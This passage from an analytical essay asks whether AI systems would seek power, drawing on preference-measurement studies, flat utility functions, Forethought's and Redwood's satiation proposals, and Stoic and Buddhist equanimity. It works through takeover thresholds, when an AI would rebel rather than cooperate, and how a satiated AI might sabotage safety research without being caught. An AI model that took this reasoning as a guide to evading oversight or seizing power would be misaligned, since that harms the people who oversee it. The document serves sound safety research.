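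Some of the flips are large. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tried four prompts meant to elicit a model's verdict on trolley problems, in which one can kill one person to save several, and found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same risky decisions as either gains or losses. The models' answers disagreed in 7.12 per cent of comparisons when the same wording was repeated, and in 34.32 per cent when the wording changed between gains and losses.

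Most of that disagreement depends on the wording in a regular way, so it is not noise in the sense of the softmax rule. The models took more risks when the prompt was worded in terms of losses. A model like this might look cautious when offered extra resources but reckless when the same bid for power would avoid a loss, and averaging its answers would hide the difference.

Changing the task a model is doing can affect its choices more than paraphrasing or changing the temperature. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. In a test of country preferences on one model, changing the task produced significant differences in 37 per cent of comparisons, against 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing the temperature. They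 also repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment with 50 outcomes. The overall order was very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks.

The ratios between utilities were much less stable than their order. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For instance, the money a model treated as equal to a human life could nearly double. Thresholds for seeking power are ratios too. If failure is worth 0 and the present situation is worth 0.3 of success, the threshold is 0.3, and a 2.47-fold increase would raise it to about 0.74. A model could therefore rank all its options the same way in an essay and a news article and still take very different risks.

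Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern in twelve models that chose between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently, and all were risk-averse. But reordering two options, or adding a third that was plainly worse than both, could change how strongly a model preferred one to the other. Reordering or adding an option changed which one the model chose only when it was close to indifferent.

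*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports the most sceptical result. It tested eight models on 15 outcomes, using five question formats. Some formats forced a choice between two outcomes. Others offered the model points and made collecting them progressively less attractive until it stopped. Hung estimates that 87.6 per cent of the variation between models' preferences depended on the format. That estimate rests on five of the models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers. Rankings from forced choices had a slightly negative correlation with rankings from one of the points games. The models' attitudes to human oversight carried over well between formats, but their attitudes to being shut down did not.

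Something stable may still lie behind the answers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found a direction in the internal activity of two models that tracked their choices between tasks, even as prompts and assumed personalities changed those choices. This suggests a shared mechanism whose output depends on the situation. To predict whether a model would seek power, we would need to know what that mechanism outputs when power is available.

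### Do the preferences move the model?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models can have preferences that don't motivate them, like a person who has firm opinions about which charity is best but never donates to it. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund either something the model had ranked high or something it had ranked low.

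Judges who couldn't see the promises preferred the entry written for the highly ranked cause 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have written better entries, since those they wrote when the prompt simply urged them to do well beat the ordinary versions 76.8 per cent of the time. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the promises altogether, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful.

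*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found more of a connection between preferences and behavior. Models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had no significant effect on how well they performed tasks as agents. The two studies suggest that a model may rank outcomes sharply without working any harder for the ones it prefers. A fitted utility function could then greatly overstate how much effort the model would make to gain power.

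Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure that willingness directly, for goals that a user sets. They object that earlier measures, including MacDermott and colleagues', mix up how hard a system tries with how able it is. (Tom Everitt worked on both papers.) Their own measure is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the agent is capable of − random performance)

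The score measures how fully a player uses their ability, whether they are weak or brilliant, from 0 for playing at random to 1 for doing their best. In one test, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly off, so it should measure several times. The researchers used each model's performance on the separate parts of the task to estimate how well it could do on the whole. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, did worse than estimated, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging the models helped only somewhat.

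This looks like aversion to effort, but the agent might instead lose track when it has to combine several skills. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate such explanations by supplementing behavioural tests with probes, which are simple programs that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes are used to recover how the agent represents its surroundings and what it plans to do. Weak motivation is a more plausible explanation when an agent represents the goal's location correctly and still moves away from it than when it has the location wrong.

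### Would the weakness last?

Developers have strong reasons to get rid of noise. An agent that takes the right step 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a hundred-step task only 37 per cent of the time. Making the agent more reliable would also help it carry out any long plan to gain power.

People can also sharpen a model's weak preferences without retraining it, by lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote over many answers. If a model chooses an option 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 65 independent answers will favour that option about 95 per cent of the time. More reasoning also seems to help. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a study on the forum LessWrong, looked at models that pick one gamble but put a higher price on another. Every model it tested was less inconsistent at its highest reasoning setting, although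 a good deal of inconsistency remained.

But greater capability may not make preferences less dependent on context. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, the writing task affected the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, the least and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most. A more capable model may detect more about its situation.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that incoherence will last. It splits a model's errors into bias, where the model keeps making the same mistake, and variance, where its mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In larger models, this share was smaller on easy questions but the same or larger on the hardest ones. The paper concludes that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue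 a wrong goal consistently.

That conclusion goes further than the measurements, which are of the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose that a small model has an error of 0.4, 50% of it from variance, and a large one has an error of 0.1, 80% of it from variance. The large model is more of a hot mess by this measure, but its variance is only 0.08, compared with 0.2 for the small model. The researchers also set the right answers for the tests, so we can learn little from them about how steadily a model would pursue an aim of its own. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, though the paper points out that an agent acting in the world often can't try again.

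A default could persist even as a model's choices become less noisy, since a model that follows instructions reliably may keep its trained habits about power. But the default holds only while the reward for power is small compared with the weight of the penalty for departing from it. If seeking power has a reward advantage of 5 and the reference policy seeks power one time in a thousand, halving the penalty weight raises the rate of power-seeking from about 13 per cent to about 96 per cent.

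## Utility functions that are flat over most outcomes

An agent that already has nearly everything it wants can have little use for power, even if it works tirelessly and chooses without random error. Someone who needs a few litres of water a day and owns a well won't risk much for a lake. In expected-utility theory, such an agent has a utility function that is flat over most outcomes, and the function can stay flat when developers make the agent more reliable.

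A flat utility function gives nearly the same number to most outcomes. "Nearly" needs a yardstick, because we can bring any two utilities as close together as we like by dividing them. The yardstick here is the gap between the agent's best and worst outcomes. A function is flat to within 1 per cent over a set of outcomes if, for every x and y in the set,

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ 0.01 · (u(best) − u(worst))

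A positive affine transformation multiplies all differences in utility by the same number, so rescaling can't create or remove flatness. The traveller with utilities of 0, 0.00075 and 0.001 still prefers Cardiff to Bangkok by a quarter of the whole range. If the utilities were 0, 995 and 1,000, the gap between the two cities would be only 0.5% of the range, and the traveller would hardly care which one it visited.

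### Ten units or a million

A convenient example is the function

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k)

where x is the amount of some resource, such as money or computing power, and k determines how quickly utility levels off. Having nothing is worth 0. Utility then rises towards 1 without ever reaching it, and every k units close about 63 per cent of the remaining distance.

Suppose an agent holds 10 units. A successful bid for power would raise its holdings to a million, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. Its threshold probability is then u(10) / u(1,000,000). The table compares three values of k with a linear function, in which every unit adds the same utility.

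| Utility function | Threshold probability | Amount needed to come within 1% of the top | Share of the range from 0 to a million above that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00001 | 990,000 | 1% |
| k = 100 | 0.10 | 461 | 99.95% |
| k = 10 | 0.63 | 46 | 99.995% |
| k = 2 | 0.993 | 9.2 | 99.999% |

The linear agent would stake everything it has on any chance of success above one in 100,000. The agent with k = 2 would do so only if its chance was above 99.3 per cent. So flatness can lower the gain from power relative to what the agent might lose, which small utilities can't do.

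All three curved functions are flat to within 1 per cent over more than 99.9 per cent of the range, yet their thresholds run from 0.10 to 0.993. The threshold depends on whether the agent has already reached the flat part. Its 10 units are just enough to get there when k = 2, but when k = 100 it would need 461 units, and 10 units give it only a tenth of the utility it could have. Raising the prize to a billion would make the k = 100 function flat over even more of the range but leave the threshold at 0.10.

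Satiation can also be exact, as when utility rises steadily up to 10 units and then stays flat. An agent with 10 units then has a threshold of exactly 1, which no chance of success can exceed. If takeover were certain to succeed and used up no resources, the agent would be indifferent, and whether it took over would depend on its tie-breaking rule.

### Flatness and risk aversion

An agent is risk-averse in a resource if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Any utility function that keeps levelling off makes an agent risk-averse, because the units it might win are worth less to it than the units it might lose. With k = $100, a sure $40 has a utility of 0.33, while a coin flip between $100 and nothing has an expected utility of 0.316. The agent would therefore choose the $40, or any other sure amount above about $38, over the coin flip.

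Forethought recommends this exponential curve as a target for AI training, with k = $100 as its running example. One attraction is the ceiling. Suppose that an AI gives itself a probability p of rebelling successfully, and a probability q of receiving a payment of x if it cooperates. It gets nothing if the rebellion fails or the humans break their promise. However vast the spoils, rebellion is worth at most p to the AI, and cooperation is worth q · (1 − exp(−x/k)). The AI therefore cooperates if

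x > k · ln(q / (q − p))

If p is 50 per cent and q is 51 per cent, the payment has to be about $394. If the AI trusts the humans more and q is 90 per cent, $81 is enough. When p is as high as q, the formula no longer applies, because the AI may prefer to rebel whatever the humans offer. A deal is always possible when the AI thinks payment is likelier than successful rebellion, and k affects only how large the payment must be. If k is $1 million, the payment in the first case rises to $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for superintelligent labour.

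Another attraction is that the agent doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. If it already has wealth w, then

u(w + x) = u(w) + exp(−w/k) · u(x)

which is a positive affine transformation of u(x). Extra wealth shrinks the differences between the agent's prospects, just as dividing its utilities by a thousand would, and so leaves its choices between the same gains and losses unchanged. People aren't like this. Most of them would bet $50 more readily with a million dollars in the bank, which makes the curve a poor model of human beings but, on Forethought's view, a good design for a machine.

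A utility curve can also level off too soon. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. With k = $100, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With k = $10, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing 0.63. Making the AI more easily satisfied gives it less reason to attempt a takeover but more reason to steal small amounts.

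A utility function that levels off also doesn't make an agent work less. Forethought argues that the size of a difference in utilities only matters for choices between gambles, so a small u(1,001) − u(1,000) doesn't mean that an AI with $1,000 won't bother to earn another dollar. Rich people slack off because they mind the effort, and an AI that didn't mind it would work for the smallest gain.

### Training models towards the curve

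Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give four language models the curve with k = $100. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a character who is risk-averse but "not timid", and put each description in the prompt of a copy of the model, called the teacher. A second copy answered open-ended questions about decisions without seeing the description, and training moved its answers towards those to which the teacher assigned high probability. The researchers left menus of gambles with numerical probabilities out of the training questions so that they could use them as a test.

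In one test question, the model has $70,000. It can take an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. If it loses either gamble, it loses everything. An agent with k = $100 takes the first gamble because both prizes are so far along the flat part of its utility function that they are worth practically the same to it, and the first gamble has the lower chance of ruin.

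The training made all four models more risk-averse, but how well it worked depended on the model. On variations of the test that hid the decision inside a larger task, or replaced the numbers with words like "likely", the two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time at best. Qwen models trained directly on menus of gambles did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. For the two Gemma models, training on menus worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too risk-averse, and wrongly rejected every gamble in a set close to the point of indifference. After training, all four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, although they had not been trained to.

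These are answers to hypothetical questions, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiments with imaginary sponsors suggest that a model's stated preferences may not lead it to act. Forethought also concedes that no one can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so developers would have to hope that caution about thousands of dollars carries over to such opportunities.

### Where the flat part lies

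The agent with k = 2 is cautious because failure would take it off the flat part of the curve, from a utility of 0.993 to 0. If failure also lies on the flat part, the caution disappears. This is why the contented agent whose utilities for failure, the present and success were 0.98, 0.99 and 1 had a threshold of only 0.5. On the curve with k = 2, those utilities correspond to about 7.8 units, 9.2 units and any very large amount, so this agent will risk losing 1.4 units for a very large gain at slightly better than even odds.

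For a vast prize, the threshold on this curve depends only on the size of the loss:

threshold = 1 − exp(−loss/k)

With k = 2, a loss of 10 units again gives 0.993, and a loss of 0.1 units gives 0.05. Contentment restrains an agent only if a failed bid for power would end that contentment. An AI that expected its developers to forgive a failed rebellion and keep paying it would have little reason to hold back.

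It also matters whether the outcomes outside the flat part are better or worse than the rest. Tarsney contrasts an "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes close to the best, with a "hard to please" agent, which finds most of them close to the worst. In the extreme case, the easy to please agent gives a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to all the others, while the hard to please agent gives 1 to one outcome and 0 to all the others.

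Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, the agent can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a probability of 3/12. Tarsney uses this pair of situations to prove his Proposition 5, that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

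| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 3/12 |

The easily pleased agent rules out the one outcome it dreads and is then certain to be satisfied. The agent that is hard to please would rather make its favourite outcome more likely. Which situation most agents prefer therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is. Someone who knows nothing about the agents' goals can't say which situation they are more likely to choose, and any ranking that puts one above the other will sometimes mislead.

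Suppose both agents can bid for absolute power, all ten outcomes are currently equally likely, and a failed bid has a utility of 0. The easily pleased agent will bid only if its chance of success is above 0.9, while the other will bid if its chance is above 0.1, even though both utility functions are flat over nine of the ten outcomes. The easily pleased agent is much safer, but it still wants power because power would let it rule out the one bad outcome.

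The exponential curve has the same feature in a severe form, because it falls steeply below zero. Forethought imagines an AI with k = 100 that counts blue paperclips as gains and red ones as losses. It would turn down an almost certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI this averse to catastrophes might seem bound to seize power to prevent them.

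Forethought's surprising conclusion is that the AI would often rather reduce the harm from a catastrophe than prevent it. Suppose that 2,000 red paperclips will appear with a probability of 20 per cent unless the AI takes over. As before, a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and cooperation has a 51 per cent chance of earning enough for 394 blue paperclips. Rebelling would cut the risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent. Cooperating would leave it at 20 per cent, but in just over half of those cases the AI would have blue paperclips that, on this curve, remove about 98 per cent of the harm. The remaining harm is equivalent to a 9.998 per cent risk of the full catastrophe, slightly below the 10 per cent risk from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

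The calculation holds only if the AI could still use its payment after the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would make the payment worthless, the AI would compare a 20 per cent risk with a 10 per cent risk and rebel. Forethought acknowledges a related problem, that such an AI might disobey an instruction that made a very small risk of catastrophe many times larger. It also advises against combining this curve with the goal of maximising welfare.

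### One unsatisfied preference

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its title with "Probably not." A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. Most people's wish for a better world has no such limit, so someone with both preferences can always use more resources. Similarly, an AI might satisfy all but one of its goals with the energy from one nuclear power plant and want the rest of the universe for the remaining goal.

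A goal that sounds modest can also have this effect. An AI that cares only about painting a particular car red could spend any amount of energy making sure the car was red and building defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. The supplement adds that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be fully satisfied. If an AI had twenty goals, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being satiable, there would be only a 36 per cent chance that all of them were.

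We can test the argument by adding a small linear goal to the exponential one:

U(x) = 0.99 · (1 − exp(−x/k)) + 0.01 · x/1,000,000

Each goal's utility runs from 0 with no resources to 1 (or practically 1) with a million units, and the linear goal gets 1 per cent of the weight. The agent again has 10 units and would lose them all if it failed.

| k | Threshold without the linear goal | Threshold with it |
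|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.626 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 0.999999998 | 0.990 |

With k = 2, the agent would run a risk of 1.7 per cent to gain power, up from 0.7 per cent. It is insatiable, as the argument implies, but nearly as cautious as before. As the last row shows, its threshold can't rise above 0.99 however easily it satisfies its main goal, so it will make a bid for power that is almost certain to succeed. The leftover goal therefore makes little difference to an AI with a poor or middling chance of success, but it could be decisive for one that could take over at will.

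A lot depends on what "1 per cent" means, though. If it means instead that the first unit of resources does 1 per cent as much for the linear goal as for the satiable one, when k = 2, then a million units contribute about 3,900 to the linear goal, while the satiable goal can never contribute more than 1. The threshold drops to about 0.0003, and would drop further with a bigger prize because this linear goal has no ceiling. An unsatisfied preference is therefore compatible with caution if it can only ever account for a small share of the agent's utility, but not if it can grow without limit.

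Forethought considered making AIs risk-averse in "points", which developers could hand out for free, but rejected the idea because an AI might also care about paperclips. If its utility rose linearly with paperclips, it could still have reason to rebel. Forethought prefers to train risk aversion in money and computing power, which an AI could use for almost any goal. It conjectures that this would make an AI risk-averse across all its goals, since an AI that valued paperclips linearly and knew how many a dollar would buy couldn't also be risk-averse in dollars.

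An agent that can never be sure its goal will stay satisfied is less of a problem than one whose goal has no limit, because the most it can gain is to remove the remaining chance of failure. Like the AI with one paperclip, an AI that is almost sure its car will stay red won't risk the car on a takeover unless success is almost certain. But if people would leave the car alone after a failed attempt, the AI has nothing to lose, and its threshold for attempting a takeover is 0. An AI with a single goal can easily be in this position. An AI with many goals is more likely to have an unsatisfied one, but also more likely to have something it would hate to lose.

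### Competing motives

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar point about what an agent must give up to succeed. His paperclip-maker who stays at home with family always has some motive to take over the world, but has a stronger motive to do something else next week. The combined preferences are insatiable in the supplement's sense, yet the person doesn't act on the insatiable part. The supplement's argument suggests that a powerful AI need not choose between the two. People who clear forests where chimpanzees live usually have nothing against chimpanzees, and they can keep the land they already farm. An AI could likewise take the Earth while keeping what it already had, so it would need some positive reason to leave the Earth to us.

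Carlsmith also doubts that we can learn much from how many ways there are for an AI to be unsatisfied. He borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but it would be silly to conclude that a particular car won't work, because carmakers select the arrangement. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motives with enough control.

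An agent will want to defend something until the end of time only if it cares about what happens that far ahead. If it only wants a coffee within five minutes, taking over the world won't help unless it can do so in that time. Developers will want AIs that can plan a year ahead, but Carlsmith points out that this is no reason for the AIs to care about the whole future. A commenter answered that developers will also train AIs to care about the law and about not harming people, and that at least some of those concerns have no time limit.

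Even an AI that can be fully satisfied might not be satisfied soon enough to spare us. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies supplement points out that an AI might be satisfied only by a whole solar system or galaxy. Its k would then be enormous, and everything humans could offer would lie on the steep part of the curve near zero, where utility is almost linear. An agent that holds a thousandth of k and would lose it all has a threshold of about 0.001. The AI might also fear that humans would build a rival superintelligence, or it might not care enough about the Earth to avoid using it up on the way to other planets.

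### Giving an AI what it already wants

Forethought wants developers to shape an AI's utility function so that it levels off. Redwood Research proposes that they find and satisfy wants that already level off and take few resources to meet. For example, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score, and developers can give high scores without spending anything. The proposal compares such wants to hunger, which doesn't make anyone a bad person but would lead most people to steal if they had no other way to eat.

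The procedure for finding the right payment resembles the one used to place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Developers choose a task and a neutral outcome, such as no payment, which the AI gets if they catch it misbehaving. They then search for a cheap reward S that the AI likes exactly as much as a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of its favourite cheap reward and a 1 per cent chance of the neutral outcome. They make real offers and honour them. If the neutral outcome has utility 0 and the favourite reward has utility 1, S has utility 0.99. The AI then receives S for each task as long as it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

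Suppose the AI believes with probability c that the developers will keep paying. Cooperation is worth 0.99 · c, a successful takeover is worth 1 and a failed one 0, so the AI attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.99 · c. If it fully trusts the developers, the threshold is 0.99. If c is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.59.

Redwood Research acknowledges several ways this bound could fail. The AI may doubt the developers' word, particularly if it thinks they will soon stop needing its trust. It may be very confident of success, rightly or wrongly. Choices between artificial lotteries might not show how it acts when unsure of its own abilities, and present-day AIs often take on tasks that are too hard for them. It may also be hiding wants that would take a lot of resources to satisfy.

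That last possibility could make satiation backfire. Redwood describes an AI whose unintended motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious, and warns that after satiation it would behave almost as if it were wholly ambitious. In our formula, if the AI has nothing at first and would have nothing after a failure, its threshold is 0. Once its easily satisfied motives are 0.99 satisfied, and it would lose that by failing, the threshold is 0.9 · 0.99, or about 0.89. The AI now has a strong reason to avoid getting caught. But if it can sabotage safety research without risk of detection, its easily satisfied motives are met either way, so its ambitious motives determine whether it does.

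The proposal includes a very small trial with Claude Opus 4.6. The author gave the model a draft of the proposal, asked it about the Stamp Act, and offered it either a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, or a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation, the model picked the donation but denied having preferences of the kind described. In the other, it declined to choose. The pick is weak evidence of the model's preferences because the author had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the alternative. The refusal is also hard to interpret. A summary of the model's reasoning included a denial that it was secretly a reward-seeker, which Redwood takes as a sign that the model considered such preferences unwelcome.

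A satiated AI may also stop trying. If S is worth 0.99, a bonus can add at most 0.01 to the AI's utility, so the AI won't do work if the effort lowers its utility by 0.02. An AI that doesn't mind effort would still work for the bonus, as Forethought would expect. Redwood Research thinks a little training might restore the effort but could cause "hedonic adaptation", after which cheap payments would no longer satisfy the AI. The proposal leaves open whether there is a basic trade-off between trying hard and being easy to satisfy.

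### Laziness and good enough

Even if satisfied AIs tend to be lazy, their laziness wouldn't be a protection, according to *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter supplement to the same book. For someone who hates doing any unnecessary work and sees an easy way to create a tireless servant, the lazy choice is to create the servant. A lazy AI could likewise build a hard-working AI, or cure its own laziness, if either took little effort. The longer *If Anyone Builds It* supplement on laziness describes people who claim to have no large ambitions, and asks whether they would refuse a trustworthy genie's offer to wipe out malaria.

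This is a good argument against relying on an aversion to effort, but it doesn't apply to flat utility functions. Suppose our agent with k = 2 and 10 units builds a servant with linear utility and puts it in charge. The servant will stake all 10 units on a one in a thousand chance of a million. The agent's own expected utility would fall from 0.993 to 0.001, so it has a strong reason not to build such a servant, or to control it closely. Forethought similarly argues that an AI with the exponential curve would have no reason to abandon it, because the AI satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and if it dislikes each of a series of independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole series.

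The If Anyone Builds It supplement raises a deeper worry, that training would produce only a "surface patch" of laziness. It argues that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler structure for a planning mind than pushing only gently and never building anything that pushes harder. It predicts that the patch will fail once developers have made the AI capable enough to cure cancer. It also argues that companies probably wouldn't try to make AIs lazy, since customers pay for persistence. Forethought thinks the exponential curve is only slightly more complex than a straight line, which would make it easier to learn than laziness. Both sides rely on intuitions about simplicity, and nobody has tested either prediction on an AI that could take over.

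A satisficer, a different kind of agent, accepts any option whose expected utility meets a set threshold, without looking for the best one. It will accept even a very destructive option that meets the threshold, and building a maximiser could be one option that does. This risk remains even though an AI that stops at a hundred paperclips sounds safer than one that wants as many as possible.

Alexander Turner, whose 2021 theorem Thorstad criticises, later extended his counting argument to satisficers that pick at random among the options above a utility threshold. Suppose a robot can get a cherry without gaining power, but must gain power to get an apple or a banana. One can then assign the three fruits utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 in each of the six possible orders, and count how often the robot chooses a fruit that requires power.

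| Bar | Fruits that clear it | Average chance of picking the apple or banana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 3 | 2/3 |

Lowering the bar doesn't change the average. With a bar of 0.9 the robot takes only its favourite fruit, like a maximiser, and with a bar of 0 it takes any fruit, but two of the three fruits require power in either case. Turner's general result covers any agent that chooses between options purely by their expected utility, including one that picks the worst. If power opens up many more outcomes than an agent could otherwise reach, most ways of assigning utilities lead the agent to favour the larger set, even if it would settle for less than the maximum.

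The robot picks an outcome at random and then steers towards it, which is very different from acting at random. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who presses buttons at random soon gets eaten, but one who picks a random late stage of the game and aims for it must first survive. So the result applies to satisficers that are good at getting what they pick. Thorstad's doubt about how much we can learn by shuffling an agent's values applies here too. The result also assumes that the satisficer has no bias towards ordinary plans. A satisficer that considers the most familiar plan first, and takes the first one that is good enough, would fetch a cup of coffee from the kitchen and never consider a takeover.

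## Equanimity in Buddhist, Stoic and Hindu thought

An agent on the flat part of its utility function has little use for power because it already has enough. For more than two thousand years, Buddhist, Stoic and Hindu teachers have recommended a different route to contentment, which is to change how one wants things so that gains no longer excite and losses no longer crush. In English, this attitude is usually called equanimity. People who have it still eat, work, raise children and, in one famous case, fight a war, so they don't seem indifferent to everything. But interpreters disagree about whether equanimity changes what people prefer or only how they feel about what they get.

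### Craving and the wish to act

The Buddha taught that suffering comes from *tanha*, the word for thirst or craving in Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Translators often render it as "desire", which makes it sound as if Buddhists try to want nothing. Webster (2005), in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, complains that many readers treat desire in Buddhism as a single thing and miss the different kinds of wanting in the texts.

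In *Buddhadhamma*'s chapter *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, the Thai monk P. A. Payutto answers critics who ask how a country could develop, or how anyone could even practise Buddhism, if nobody wanted anything. He replies that craving is only one kind of desire. It aims to acquire pleasant things, avoid unpleasant ones and keep the self secure. *Chanda*, or wholesome desire, is wanting things to be in their best condition and wanting to help get them there. Payutto gives the example of Sarah, who sweeps a dirty floor because she wants it clean, and Harry, who sweeps because his mother has promised him sweets. Sarah enjoys both the sweeping and the clean floor. Harry doesn't care how well he does the job, and would stop if he could get the sweets some other way.

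Harry and Sarah both have preferences, and we could write down a utility function for each. Sarah may well be more persistent. Payutto thinks that craving leads to inaction more often than to action, because someone like Harry would rather have the sweets without the work. Someone moved by chanda keeps going until the job is done.

He also says that craving brings a sense of being an owner, and that the owner wants power in order to get and consume as much as possible without interference. This is close to the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, but power can be useful without a sense of ownership. Someone who wanted every floor in the country to be clean, and took no credit for it, could still benefit from commanding thousands of sweepers.

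The Pali texts don't observe this distinction consistently. In one discourse the Buddha calls chanda the root of suffering, where it means the same as craving. Elsewhere he tells monks to generate chanda for getting rid of bad states of mind. Payutto keeps the two words apart for convenience, as some later commentaries do.

The Pali word for equanimity, *upekkha*, literally means taking up a balanced view, according to Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Perfection of Equanimity*. Scholars in Myanmar traditionally translated it as "indifference", which readers can mistake for negligence, but an equanimous person still pays attention. Buddhist teachers call dull indifference the "near enemy" of equanimity because the two look alike from outside. In both cases the person doesn't get upset, but the indifferent person hasn't really noticed what is at stake.

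Buddhist meditators traditionally cultivate equanimity last, after loving-kindness, compassion and gladness at other people's success. An old comparison likens these four attitudes to a mother's feelings about her four sons. She wants her small child to grow up, her sick son to recover and her adolescent son to enjoy his youth. Equanimity is like her attitude toward the fourth, who is busy with his own affairs and whom she doesn't worry about. Presumably she would still prefer that he do well, and would come if he fell ill.

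### Wanting to stop wanting

Anyone who tries to end craving seems to need a desire to end it. In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, a discourse from the Pali scriptures, Uṇṇābha asks Ānanda, one of the Buddha's closest disciples, what the holy life is for. Ānanda answers that its aim is to abandon desire, and that the practice includes a kind of concentration founded on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that such a path could never end, since nobody can abandon desire by means of desire. Ānanda asks whether he had wanted to come to the monastery, and whether that desire went away when he arrived. Uṇṇābha agrees that he had and that it did. Ānanda says that, in the same way, a person who attains full awakening no longer has the desire to attain it.

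In *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1979), the philosopher A. L. Herman argued that people who desire to stop desiring only replace one desire with another, and so never succeed. In his view, when they see that there is no way out, they let go of both the goal and the effort to reach it, and this letting go is the desirelessness they sought.

Alt replied in *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1980) that a person can start by adding one desire, the desire to have none, which will disappear once it is satisfied. Similarly, someone told to jump has to bend their knees first, and doesn't disobey by briefly moving down. Alt added that whether anyone could lose every desire depends on what counts as one. Nobody could if needs are desires, but perhaps some people could if only lusts and cravings count.

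Visvader (1980), in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"*, agreed that people can sometimes give up their desires by first adding to them. But he thought it naive to expect the last desire to vanish by itself, because removing particular desires does not help people who still have the ignorant mind that keeps producing them. Herman then clarified in *Ah, but there is a paradox of desire in Buddhism* (1980) that he had meant a practical impossibility, not a logical one. He compared it with Henry Sidgwick's paradox of hedonism, in which people who aim too directly at pleasure get less of it, so a sensible hedonist will sometimes avoid thinking about that goal. Webster asks whether letting go escapes the puzzle any better, since we may have to desire to let go.

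Ānanda's reply seems to resolve the logical puzzle. An agent can care about its own future state of mind, so it can, without contradiction, give its highest utility to a future in which it no longer prefers anything to anything else. Until then, it pursues this goal as it would any other. For example, a monk who expects to reach awakening sooner in a quiet valley has a reason to want control of the valley. Someone who wants a throne and expects meditation to end that desire has a reason not to meditate.

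### Health, wealth and the archer

The Stoics, a philosophical school founded in Athens around 300 BC, held that virtue is the only good and that nothing else makes a life happier or more miserable. They therefore called health and wealth "indifferent", but still thought that people should normally choose health over sickness. In Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931 translation), the Roman statesman Cato reconciles these views on the school's behalf. He explains that Zeno, its founder, described things like health as "promoted" or "preferred", a term he took from royal courts. Health is like a minister whom the king promotes to high office, while virtue is like the king, whom nobody describes as promoted.

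Aristo, a dissident Stoic, thought there was no reason to prefer health to sickness. Cato replies that this would throw the whole of life into confusion and leave wisdom without a function, because a wise person shows wisdom by choosing well. This is a good objection to any form of total indifference.

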